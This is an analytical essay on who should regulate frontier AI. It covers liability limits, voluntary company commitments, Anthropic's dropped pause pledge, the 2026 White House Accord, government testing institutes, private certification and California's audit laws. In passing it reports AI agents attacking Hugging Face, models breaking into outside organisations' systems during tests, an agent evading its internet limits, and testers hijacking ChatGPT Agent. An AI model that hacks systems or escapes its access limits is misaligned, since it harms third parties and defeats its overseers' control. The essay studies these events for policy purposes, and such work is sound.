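Supporters of a minimal state would prefer lawsuits to regulation, and lawsuits work well as long as the company can pay. Suppose a firm has assets of $50 million and there is a 1 per cent chance that its product will cause $40 million of harm. The firm would have to pay for all of the harm, so its expected loss equals the expected harm, $400,000. It therefore has a financial reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

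Now suppose the harm would be 1,000. The expected harm is 1 per cent of that, or 10. But the firm cannot lose more than the 50 it has, so its expected loss is only 0.5. Liability therefore gives it a reason to spend at most 0.5 on removing the risk, although doing so is worth 10 to society. A precaution that costs 2 and halves the danger would save the public 5 but the firm only 0.25, so a firm that considered only its finances would not take it. In general, if *p* is the probability of an accident, *H* the harm and *A* the firm's assets, liability leaves out *p* × (*H* − *A*) of the expected harm whenever *H* is larger than *A*. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders.

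The largest AI companies have far more than 50 million dollars to lose. The National reported that Anthropic was preparing in November 2026 to list its shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion to $1.45 trillion, and that its prospectus mentions biological weapons and systems escaping human control among the risks. A company of that size could pay for nearly any ordinary accident, so liability gives it a stronger incentive to prevent accidents than it gives a start-up. But David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic on that scale, the damage would be at least eleven times Anthropic's valuation. The victims would recover much less than that valuation, because the shares of a company responsible for a pandemic would be nearly worthless by the time anyone sued.

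Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer that had to cover the whole 1,000 in the example would charge at least 10, and if it charged safer firms less, the firm would save 10 by removing the risk. This works only if the insurer can judge how dangerous a model is and can afford to pay the claim. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from certain policies.

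The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, he would let courts add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. If the fault in the example had a 25 per cent chance of causing a minor accident first, punitive damages of 38, which the firm could afford, would add 9.5 to its expected costs. This is the amount that ordinary liability left out. If the chance were only 10 per cent, the damages would have to be 95, which the firm could not pay. His proposal therefore suits dangers that usually cause a minor accident before a disaster.

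American law already covers some of what AI companies do. In September 2026 a legal non-profit sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, argues that companies are liable under consumer-protection law for what their autonomous agents do, though criminal hacking laws may not be so broad. A hacking victim knows whom to sue when the company admits that the agents were its own, but someone who loses money to a fraudster may never learn which model wrote the messages. If only one victim in four could prove the connection, the expected loss of the firm with assets of 50 would fall from 0.5 to 0.125.

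### What became of earlier promises

Companies can also promise to do more than the law requires, and many have. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated a document describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. The most detailed study of whether companies keep such promises covers eight earlier commitments, which fifteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and Apple adopted in 2024.

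In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses or limits staff access to a model's parameters. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

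The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), while Apple scored 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The firms closest to the frontier did best, which is somewhat reassuring because their models are also the most likely to be dangerous.

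The scores on individual indicators suggest that companies were most reliable about the promises that also helped them sell their products. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues remark the market clearly rewards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Eleven companies got no points for protecting their models' parameters from theft. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure must be right, because only five companies scored any points and none got more than two-thirds of them, so the average across all sixteen cannot be above 21 per cent.)

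But a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. Only the commitment to public reporting required companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its models. Some scores are too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company acted against it elsewhere. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the promises, or whether a law would have achieved more. Wang and colleagues concede that there is still little evidence on how voluntary and mandatory rules compare.

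The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules on AI, asks outside experts to grade developers on a wider range of practices. Its December 2025 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, among them Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, a D or slightly lower. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of systems much more capable than today's. These grades depend on the judgement of a small panel that the institute chose, so the difference between a C and a C+ means little. The low marks for planning are harder to dismiss, because the companies say they are trying to build such systems.

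### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company reconsidering a promise because of its competitors. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

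Anthropic's main reason for replacing its old pledge was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. It argued that if it stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the position from which it does safety research. It also complained that governments had moved slowly on AI safety. It now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

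Anthropic's reasoning is sound if its rivals really would carry on regardless, and changing the policy openly was more honest than keeping a pledge the company no longer meant to honour. But if the reasoning is right, it is also a good argument against relying on pledges. A promise to pause matters most when several companies are close to building something dangerous, which is when a company is least likely to have a significant lead. A critic could add that every developer can say the same about the others, so each continues for fear that the rest will. Nobody outside Anthropic could hold it to the 2023 policy, because the company had written the policy and was free to rewrite it.

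### The White House Accord

The document that Trump and the companies signed on 29 September 2026 is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. It is one page long. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with him. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms, which set out four layers of control in each company:

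- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
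- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

The measures in the Accord are not currently law. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, is by a former staff member of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The article points out that the Accord has the force of neither a statute nor an executive order, and that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers, wording that nobody can breach. This is slightly unfair, because the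 text quoted by The Western Journal also says each company is "committed to doing this", but the Accord sets no penalty for a company that does nothing.

It would also be hard to say whether a company had done enough. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI policy expert quoted in Nautilus, observed that the agreement does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or specify how to measure them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and an easy test and still comply. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more cautious. On the day he signed it, he told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026).

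The Accord became somewhat more definite on 3 December, when officials met the signatories and announced several dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. The public will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor if the company names it, but may not learn whether the auditor found anything wrong, because the reports go to the company's own board. Based on the 2023 promises, Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report some months after making a commitment to show what they had done about it, but the Accord's published terms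 do not require one.

Laws against deception can give a company's public promises some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, still pursues companies that make false statements about what their AI products can do, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. If a company falsely told its customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC might well treat this as deception. But these laws only prohibit a company from lying about its safety measures, and it can comply by promising less. The administration has also told the FTC to avoid theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation.

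### What companies have done unprompted

Several events of 2026 suggest that AI companies care about more than money. Anthropic at first gave only a small group of trusted partners access to its model Mythos, and when it added 150 organisations in June, it still had not released the model to the public, according to Fortune (2026). In July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got round the limits on its internet access, and a few days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. No regulator had ordered the companies to do any of these things. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models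 would help novices develop biological weapons.

Companies have some incentives to make AI safe. A bank will not buy an assistant that leaks its clients' data, and good engineers may not want to work for a company they consider reckless. A company that causes a scandal has reason to fear harsh legislation. Executives who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone also have a personal interest in preventing that, apart from profit.

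Companies also know more about their models than anyone else. They can see how a model behaves during training and can change a safeguard in an afternoon, while a legislature may need a year to amend a rule. In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), Shavell counted a company's superior knowledge as a reason to prefer liability to detailed regulation, but its inability to pay for the harm and its chance of escaping a lawsuit as reasons for regulation. All three conditions apply to frontier AI, which favours rules that set what a company must achieve or disclose and leave the engineering to the company.

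However, customers pay for safety that protects themselves, which leaves a gap in companies' incentives to protect everyone else. Paying for safety can work well for airlines, because a crash kills the passengers and everybody hears about it. But the bank gains nothing if its supplier's model refuses to help a stranger make a toxin, and it may not know whether the model would refuse. Reputation protects outsiders mainly after an accident, when people know whom to blame. OpenAI made both of its September decisions after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so the decisions are good evidence that the company responds to serious warnings, but weaker evidence that it would have acted without one.

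OpenAI also decided by itself when to stop, and it will decide when the risk is low enough to start again. Cordelli's objection applies even if OpenAI decides well. OpenAI's competitors also made no promise to wait.

### Why companies ask for rules

Many of the companies say they do not want to carry this responsibility alone. In September 2026, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" argued for slowing the development of new models until safeguards could catch up. According to Nautilus, he thought the most effective way to do this would be to regulate all US frontier AI companies. The rules would require transparency and third-party audits, and evaluators would work permanently inside the companies. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit such evaluators, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right." A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was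 calling for mandatory national safety rules.

Amodei and Altman then took the request to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei asked governments to establish common standards for testing and to work out how to verify what models can do. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, replied that the companies were right that it "cannot be left to them to prevent disaster".

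One would expect these requests from companies that care about safety and fear losing ground to competitors, because a rule that binds everyone removes the disadvantage of being careful. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, and seven months later its chief executive asked for rules that would slow all the American companies together. These positions are consistent, since a company can refuse to stop by itself while supporting a rule that would make everyone stop.

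Requests for safety rules are also what one would expect from AI companies that want to keep out new competitors. George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company worth more than a trillion dollars could easily afford a compliance programme that costs $20 million a year, but the same programme could bankrupt a start-up that has raised $30 million. Law360 reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, has doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions. His suspicion about the exemptions is reasonable, because competitors who agree to slow down together may make the world safer but may also be able to charge more for the models they already sell.

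The companies' record on actual bills does not fit very well with the cynical account that they want regulation as a barrier to newcomers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it only lukewarm approval after securing amendments, and the governor vetoed it. This suggests that the big developers saw the bill as a burden on themselves. It also gives some reason to doubt their general statements in favour of regulation, because it is easy to support rules that nobody has written yet. In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed Trump's order on voluntary reviews of frontier models.

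A company's motive for supporting a rule does not settle whether the rule is good, but it does matter for the details, where a self-interested company would try to gain an advantage. Legislators can reduce this danger by basing duties on what a model can do, so that a small firm with a harmless product has nothing to comply with. They can also limit any antitrust exemption to agreements about safety, exclude agreements about prices and customers, and require a public authority to be present at the talks. If the companies that asked for regulation then lobbied against these conditions, Ferguson would have better grounds for his doubts.

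## Are governments able and fit to do the job?

A government could owe its citizens protection from dangerous AI and still be the wrong body to regulate it, just as a father whose child needs an operation has a duty to get her one but should not operate himself. Sceptics doubt that officials know enough or act quickly enough, and they fear that industries will capture the regulators or that the state itself will misuse AI. Some would have private organisations do most of the regulating.

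### Knowledge and speed

AI developers can change their methods faster than legislators can update legal definitions. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) notes that many proposed rules identified the most advanced models by thresholds, such as the amount of computation used in training. Developers then began adding a stage of training to improve models' reasoning, and many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models, although they were plainly at the frontier. Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, also doubts that legislatures will fund competent agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls on AI chips. These controls have often had bipartisan support, yet when Ball wrote, the bureau was underfunded and relied on outdated computer systems.

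Britain's AI Security Institute, which Sunak announced in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a good test of these doubts. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, praised the intention to understand the facts before jumping to solutions. The AI Security Institute's *About* lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public compute. The institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AI companies let it test leading models before release. Even Ball concedes that by most accounts the British and American institutes have hired able experts, despite government pay scales that usually deter them.

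These testers have found problems that a company had missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that American government testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought an attacker could not exploit the flaws. The testers then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

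In 2026 the British institute also tested the methods that companies and governments use to judge and limit danger. In July it warned that cheap tests can make a model look safer than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model may fail to break into a computer system in a short attempt but succeed in a longer, more expensive one. In October the institute examined a safeguard for open-weight models that work with proteins, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the training data. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* reports that this was effective, but that further training of the finished model might undo it. A company that has already published such a model has little reason to look into this, but a government deciding whether to rely on the safeguard would want to know.

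However, testing before release does not catch everything. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich, a research programme manager at an American AI safety non-profit, says that some risks appear only once people are using a system, and that evaluations tend to lag behind deployment.

The institute also depends on the companies it examines. Sunak proposed no power to compel access, and in October 2026 the government was still only "examining stronger legal protections", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The AI minister said that month that the institute was evaluating the latest models after work with their developers and the US government, which suggests that Britain may need US cooperation as well as the companies'. Britain's new biosecurity initiative will also rely on AI companies.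 It will receive £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). A company that dislikes the institute's findings could reduce its contribution.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, so Britain spends more than eight times as much, although most of the leading developers outside China are American. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion piece by a student, says the Trump administration proposed cutting the parent institute's budget by more than 40 per cent.

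This supports Ball's prediction that Congress will underfund the work, but it doesn't show that governments are incapable of it. The United States could match the British budget for less than $100 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that Britain announced another £120 million for its institute on 24 October 2026. A regulator also needs less knowledge than a developer. It needs only enough to ask for the right tests and recognise a bad answer, much as a tax inspector can audit a bank without being able to run one.

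Speed is a harder problem, because an agency that discovers a danger may have no legal power to act on it. The Progressive article criticizes the fact that companies in California have fifteen days to report a catastrophic incident and that no public body can do anything about it afterwards. It calls for legislators to create emergency powers in advance, including a power to shut down a dangerous system. Officials could then act within hours, without waiting for a new law, but somebody would have to make sure they did not use the power for other purposes.

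### Capture and cost

Industries can shape regulation for their own benefit, as Stigler warned, even when nobody is corrupt. Ball explains how by drawing on public choice economics, which studies regulators as people with their own careers and incentives. Officials who spend their days talking to a company's engineers, and who know less than they do, find it hard not to defer to them. According to the Mail & Guardian, some political leaders suspect that AI companies want their own executives installed as gatekeepers.

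The British institute shows why this is hard to avoid. It is credible partly because its leaders have worked at AI companies. Its chief technology officer, who is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. A rule against hiring from the industry would make the institute more independent but much less knowledgeable. Britain could reduce the danger while losing less of that knowledge by making officials sell any shares in AI companies and wait before returning to the industry.

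Ball is more worried about capture by industries that AI threatens. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies have reasons to slow AI down, and he fears that a single general regulator would give them one place to lobby. They might persuade it, for example, to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. A patient who cannot afford a doctor would lose a cheap source of advice, and the rule would do nothing about pathogens or cyberattacks. This risk is a good reason to limit a safety regulator to a short list of severe dangers and leave disputes about jobs and professions to the legislature, as Ball recommends.

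How much AI rules cost is less clear. Ball argues from theory and from experience with other technologies, and gives no figure for what any AI rule has cost. The European Commission forecast in 2021 that its proposed AI Act would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. The cost of California's new laws on AI auditors cannot be measured yet, because the laws' main requirements have not begun to apply.

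Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (Janssen et al., 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Losses that large are a reason to worry about the side effects of regulation. But the GDPR covers anyone who handles personal data, including students with hobby projects, while most proposals for frontier AI would directly cover only a few very large developers. The study also didn't measure how much privacy people gained.

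Overlapping rules add to the cost. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The complaint is fair, but legislators can reduce the overlap. One of the laws requires the state to accept, as far as practicable, existing audits that meet substantially similar requirements.

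The Mail & Guardian replies that concerns about capture and cost should be taken seriously but do not justify having no rules. Capture is also a weak argument for self-regulation, because a company that regulates itself already writes the rules and judges its own compliance.

### The state as a danger

In Britain's Budget of October 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, called national security the first duty of any government, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Budget funded the AI Security Institute and gave £400 million to equip the Army with the latest drones. Both may be sensible, but Healey's premise, which Sunak and The Elders share, supports military uses of AI as readily as safety tests.

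Governments can also use a duty of security to justify much worse, because the duty has no obvious limit. If a government read everybody's conversations with chatbots, it would probably catch a few people planning attacks, and an official could argue that not reading them would fail to protect the public. If the evidence for the threat is secret, citizens have to take the official's word for it. The power to approve models is also open to abuse, because officials who can delay a company's product can demand other things in return for approving it, such as its users' data or answers that flatter the government.

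Some safety measures are also tools of surveillance. One proposal would have AI chips inspect their own calculations so that the authorities could detect dangerous uses. Ball objects that this would at least put a compulsory security weakness in every advanced chip, and at worst let the government watch all the computing done on those chips. Foreign spies could use the same weakness. He notes that Chinese hackers who broke into American telephone networks relied at least partly on a wiretapping system that the law had required the companies to install.

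A government may also want fewer safeguards than a company does. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) counts the declaration among the federal measures that California's governor was responding to the next month. Even someone who thinks elected governments should decide how to defend the country can find it alarming that officials tried to punish a supplier for setting conditions on the use of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measure in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel one.

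The argument for government responsibility therefore also needs the premise that the people who use these powers must answer to somebody outside the executive. Courts can provide part of this accountability. The European Court of Human Rights, which developed the duty to protect, also limits what governments may do in the name of that duty. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security, but found that Britain's system violated the right to private life, partly because ministers, rather than an independent body, had approved the warrants.

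Judges usually act late, though, and only if somebody sues. A legislature can set limits earlier. It can specify which dangers an agency may test for, forbid the agency to pass users' data to the police, and make its emergency powers expire unless the legislature renews them. Other public bodies can also resist. An order from the California Governor's Office (2026) directs the state's chief information security officer to review new federal designations of companies as supply-chain risks. If the officer finds a designation improper, the state will issue guidance so its departments can easily keep buying from the company.

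Secrecy is the hardest of these problems, because publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers. California lets the private auditors it approves remove sensitive material from their annual reports, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. This is a reasonable compromise, and a government could follow the same rule in its own reviews of AI models. The American framework for federal reviews was much less open, since the framework itself was still confidential in September 2026.

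### Licensed private governance

Private organisations already do some safety work that no government could easily do. In October 2026, according to The Straits Times, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. PHP's maintainers can write a fix that works in every country, while a national agency can protect only the systems it controls. *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026), a Semafor column from September, quotes Samm Sacks, an expert on technology in the United States and China: "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders". Her remark is a good reason not to rely on governments alone, but it does not show who should decide whether a company may release a model that finds such flaws.

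Ball has a detailed proposal for dividing the work. He accepts that AI companies should bear at least some of the cost of the harm they cause to others, but he asks why the government should have a monopoly on regulating them. His system would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a public commission. The commission licenses several private governance organisations, which must be technically competent and independent of the AI industry.
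2. Each organisation publishes standards for safety and security. An AI developer can seek a certificate from one of them or stay out of the system.
3. The organisation audits every developer it has certified once a year and withdraws the certificate from any that breaks its standards.
4. While a developer is certified, victims cannot sue it in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) over what other people do with its models. They can still sue if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its own use of a model caused the harm.
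5. The commission regularly reviews the organisations and can revoke the licence of one that neglects its job. Every developer certified by that organisation then loses its immunity.

The immunity gives developers a reason to join. Ball defends it by comparing AI with telephones: victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. The last step is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient organisation. If two developers share a lax organisation and one developer's model causes a disaster, the commission could revoke the organisation's licence. The other developer would then lose its protection too, so both have a reason to choose a strict organisation from the start. Ball hopes that competition will also keep costs down and let organisations specialise, for example in open-weight models.

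This depends on the commission being willing to revoke an organisation's licence. It acts against an organisation only after finding serious failures, and revoking a licence would expose careful developers to lawsuits along with careless ones, so it might well hesitate if the organisation had certified half the industry. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the companies that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to securities that later collapsed. The risk of losing their reputations and official recognition did not stop them.

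The reward also limits how strict the system's standards can be. In the earlier example, a firm with assets of $50 million faced an expected loss of only $500,000 from an accident whose expected harm to the public was $10 million. If a customer's misuse would cause that accident, immunity is worth at most $500,000 to the firm. The firm would not join a system whose standards cost it $2 million unless certification also brought in customers. Ball expects corporate customers to value certification. But for catastrophes that no firm could pay for, a voluntary system whose reward is immunity has much the same weakness as liability, because a firm can lose no more than its assets.

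Gabriela Ramos makes a more basic objection to private oversight in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, arguing that companies selling AI should not be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society accepts. She is responding to Amodei's plans and to those of Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, who wants a standard-setting body run as a public-private partnership. Ball's safeguards answer part of her objection. He suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and capping the proportion who come from the industry. He also leaves the power to license with a public body. The White House Accord, by contrast, provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*.

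### What California enacted

The California bill SB 813 was at first very close to Ball's idea. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The March 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over AI certified by a private organisation, and the state's attorney general would have chosen the certifying organisations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

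The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps the private organisations but drops the immunity. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, and must set up procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, poor work or false statements. A developer may pay such an organisation at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls this provision unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

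Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, it requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI developers' compliance with state law to be registered. Auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their records for at least ten years. Anyone who was responsible for a system at the developer within the previous twelve months may not help audit it. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

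Neither law requires developers to have an audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Both laws still allow developers to assess themselves, but they make it easier for a developer to find a credible outside examiner and for legislators to require one later. Newsom seems to have wanted to go further quickly. On 18 September he ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward to 2027, and asked for expert advice by mid-November on placing verifiers inside the leading AI companies and on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

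Ball's system would let a government exercise its responsibility, since he describes the public commission as the source of all the private organisations' authority. But he would let those organisations write the standards, and a safety standard is partly a decision about acceptable risk, which by Cordelli's reasoning belongs to public institutions. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually set targets for the private organisations, such as a maximum number of incidents involving injury or damage to property. The public would then decide how much risk to accept, and the organisations would compete to find the best way of staying below it. For the most severe dangers, lawmakers would have to set the targets at the start, because learning an acceptable level from experience would mean letting catastrophes happen first.

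## In what ways does AI cross borders, and in what ways does it not?

A legislature can set limits on risk only for the companies and machines its laws reach, but the AI that endangers its citizens may be elsewhere. AI can cross borders in at least six ways. Companies supply AI services from abroad, and some publish models for anyone to copy. Rivals steal or imitate models. Attackers use models made in other countries, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, get into foreign computers without anyone intending it. AI also affects markets and information that many countries share. Which government is best placed to prevent harm depends on how the AI crosses the border, and sometimes no government can prevent it.

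### Services supplied from abroad

When someone in Nairobi asks ChatGPT a question, a data centre that is probably in another country processes it and sends back the answer. Nothing passes through customs, and the company doesn't need an office in Kenya. But the model stays on the company's servers, so the company can alter it, refuse a customer or withdraw from a country within a day. The company's own government can order it to do so, as the United States did in June 2026 when it restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The user's government can threaten to fine the company or block the service.

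At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check. During those weeks, people could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, so the order could not have stopped a determined criminal, though it did stop most ordinary use.

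Data also flows in the other direction. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which investigated OpenAI, says the company trained its models on text from licensed sources and the public internet. Text written by Canadians who have never used ChatGPT may therefore have helped train it. When a company supplies AI from abroad, governments can still deal with the company, and companies often comply with the laws of countries where they have customers. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges in *The Australian Online Safety Act* that it has obligations under Australia's law on harmful content.

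### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model crosses a border as a file. Once people have copied it, the developer cannot switch it off, see what they use it for or correct a fault in their copies. People can also train their copies further, which may remove the model's safeguards. The developer's government can prevent publication or set conditions on it, but only before the model is released. A later order could make a website delete the file, but it would not affect the copies people already have.

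In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather and process military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the use was unauthorised. But the licence only gives Meta the right to sue, which would do little against a foreign army. Reuters could not confirm how capable ChatBIT was, and Meta said that a single outdated American model was unimportant to a country investing so much in its own AI. The case shows that a foreign military can use a published model against the developer's wishes, but not that the Chinese military gained much by doing so.

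Current open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in May 2026 that the best of them were about four months behind the best models overall. Suppose a company finds that its newest model is dangerous and restricts access to it. If that gap holds, a model of similar general ability will be free to download about four months later, so a government that persuaded the company to be careful will have gained roughly that much time.

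This estimate is about general ability, and a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or more slowly. For example, a developer may leave information about pathogens out of the training data, which could make its model much less useful for biology than for programming. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. The largest open-weight models need servers with several expensive chips, so most hobbyists can't run them, but criminals can rent such servers and states can buy them.

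Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. A Chinese ban on publishing such models would therefore affect much more of the supply than an American ban, which would leave most of it untouched. This gives the Chinese government more power over which of these models an American or European criminal can download than the criminal's own government has.

### Theft and imitation

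A thief could copy a model's parameters even if the company keeps them secret, and could then run the model without paying to train it and without the company's monitoring. The best-documented cases so far involve designs and answers rather than parameters.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While secretly working with Chinese technology companies, he had copied confidential files about the chips and data centres that Google uses for AI. The American government could prosecute him because he and his employer were both in California. If he had moved to China before his arrest, the government could have done little more than indict him.

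A developer can imitate a rival's model without an insider's help, through a method called distillation. It sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might have, which helps explain why the practice is hard to notice. Anthropic competes with these developers and has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. If the accusation is true, the three developers may have acquired some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards, since a developer can choose which answers to train on.

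The United States can punish theft on its territory, require laboratories to protect their models' parameters, and let companies share information about suspicious accounts. Only China can punish imitators who stay in China, and it has little reason to, because the imitation helps its industry.

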